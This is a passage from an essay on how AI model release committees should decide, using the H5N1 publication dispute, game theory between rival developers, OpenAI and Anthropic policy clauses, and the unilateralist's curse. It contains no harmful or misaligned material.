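The release committee can try a small version with 15 scenarios, which combine its five forecasts with three values for the loss (4, 40 and 400). If staging still cuts the expected loss to 15% of its level under full release, and an option counts as tolerable when it comes within 0.5 of the best one, then full release is tolerable in nine scenarios, staged release in 12 and withholding in seven.

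Staged release fails in the three scenarios where p multiplied by the loss is 8 or more, so the members can look for a version that does better in those. Suppose a stricter version, with fewer users and closer monitoring, has a benefit of 0.5 instead of 0.6 but cuts the expected loss to 5%. It is tolerable in 14 scenarios and fails only if p is 20% and the loss is 400. The member who forecasts 20% and the one who forecasts 0.1% could both support it without changing their forecasts.

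The method's weakness is that the 14 out of 15 depends on which scenarios the committee includes, so it isn't a probability. Adding ten more scenarios with a loss of 400 would make withholding look much better. The limit of 0.5 is also a value judgement. The method is more useful for improving an option than for proving it is the right one.

### How a biosecurity board changed its advice

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, faced a similar choice in 2011 when it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans.

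The papers could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. They could also help someone make a pandemic virus, and nobody could recall them once they were public. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and officials with a good reason to see the missing details would get them privately.

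This was a kind of staged release, but US officials could not find a practical way to share the details with selected people around the world, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mainly flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. Fouchier explained that his virus was less deadly than many people had thought, since the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. The members also heard new evidence about how the research could help monitor wild viruses, and a classified briefing about the risk of misuse. They voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to support Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

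The six who voted against Fouchier's paper still thought its details could help someone do harm. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had planned the March meeting in a way that favoured the result. In his view, the board had heard too much from people with an interest in publication and too little from independent experts who disagreed.

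The board was right to reconsider its advice, because the delay had produced evidence about how deadly Fouchier's virus was. But we can't tell from the vote how much that evidence mattered. The members had also learned that their preferred compromise was unworkable, which would have led some of them to favour full publication even if their forecasts hadn't changed. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm since. This is weak evidence that the majority was right, for the same reason that ten uneventful model releases are weak evidence.

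A release committee should check that a compromise is workable before recommending it. If staged release were impossible, the five members would have to choose between full release and withholding, which are equally good when p is 2.5%. Full release would then be better under the logarithmic pool and withholding would be better under the mean, so the choice of pool would matter much more than it does with staging available.

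### When a rival might release anyway

All these calculations assume that the committee's decision doesn't affect what other developers do. Suppose two developers have similar models. If only one releases, its users gain 1 and the expected harm to the world is 2. If both release, each developer's users gain 0.6 and the total expected harm rises only to 2.2, because attackers need only one of the models.

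A developer that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, because releasing would bring a benefit of 1 and a harm of 2. If it expects the rival to release, it should release too, because its own release would add a benefit of 0.6 and a harm of only 0.2. The two options are equally good when the rival is 71% likely to release. If each developer thinks the other is more likely than that to release, both release and the world loses 1 overall (1.2 − 2.2), though each can truthfully tell its committee that its own release made little difference. If each had trusted the other to hold back, neither would have released and the world would have lost nothing.

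OpenAI and Anthropic both account for rival developers in their rules. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of ability. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in August, so this rule may change.

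Anthropic's clause applies when the company judges that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other systems already make some of that risk unavoidable. Anthropic must then describe its rivals' abilities and safeguards, explain how they affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, approval by the two executives is enough.

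The best argument for such clauses is that a committee should consider what its decision would change. If criminals can already get the same help from another model, withholding this one protects few people and denies users its benefits. A careful developer that stops may also let less careful ones take the lead, which is Anthropic's main reason for no longer promising to pause unilaterally.

But the clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's requirement to stay "more protective" than the other developer prevents it from matching a reckless rival, though it could still lower its standards almost to the rival's level. A company also has an interest in believing that a rival is about to release. OpenAI's clause deals with this fairly well by requiring a confirmed event, not just a forecast that someone will probably release within three months.

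Both companies also measure some abilities against a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons of this kind uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents each new model in a series from looking harmless because it is compared only with the last. The rating stays high whatever rivals do, so a committee that wants weaker safeguards has to argue for them openly.

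Anthropic makes a promise in the other direction for when it is ahead. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The burden of proof matters here too, because the promise doesn't apply when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Amodei's estimate that the leading US developers are usually within months of one another suggests that the promise will seldom apply.

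### Five committees, one dangerous model

Having several rival developers also makes a dangerous release more likely, even when all of them are careful and honest. Suppose five companies have the same dangerous model, and each company's committee independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. One release is enough to put the model in attackers' hands, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic committee.

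Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It is the reverse of the problem with vetoes, where the most pessimistic member decides. To bring the overall chance back to 10%, each of the five committees would have to cut its own chance of a mistake to about 2.1%. The overall chance and the cut needed are both smaller if the committees tend to make the same mistakes, because they will then usually either all approve a model that should be held back or all reject it.

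Bostrom and his colleagues argue that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They could discuss the decision together, defer to what the majority would choose, or ask what they would conclude if they knew their own judgement was decisive. The committee member whose vote mattered only if the other four had voted "safe" reasoned in a similar way, except that here the others have all decided against acting.

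The refusals can be very strong evidence. Suppose the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before any review, and each committee independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one committee clears it and then learns that the other four refused, the odds that it is safe are 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729, so the committee should change its mind. A committee that considered only marginal risk would have no reason to, because it would treat a rival as a source of risk and ignore the evidence in the rival's decision.

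Companies hold models back for many reasons, including cost, and seldom publish their committees' conclusions. A committee usually can't tell whether a rival has refused to release a similar model or doesn't have one yet. It would help if companies shared their committees' conclusions in confidence, or through an outside assessor who works with several companies.

Deferring to other developers is also risky. If four careless companies have released similar models, a fifth that follows the majority will release its own. Other companies' releases are good evidence of safety only if their committees examined the risk carefully and independently. The fifth company's committee should ask to see their reasons. If the others released mainly because they expected everyone else to, the committee has learned almost nothing about whether the model is safe.
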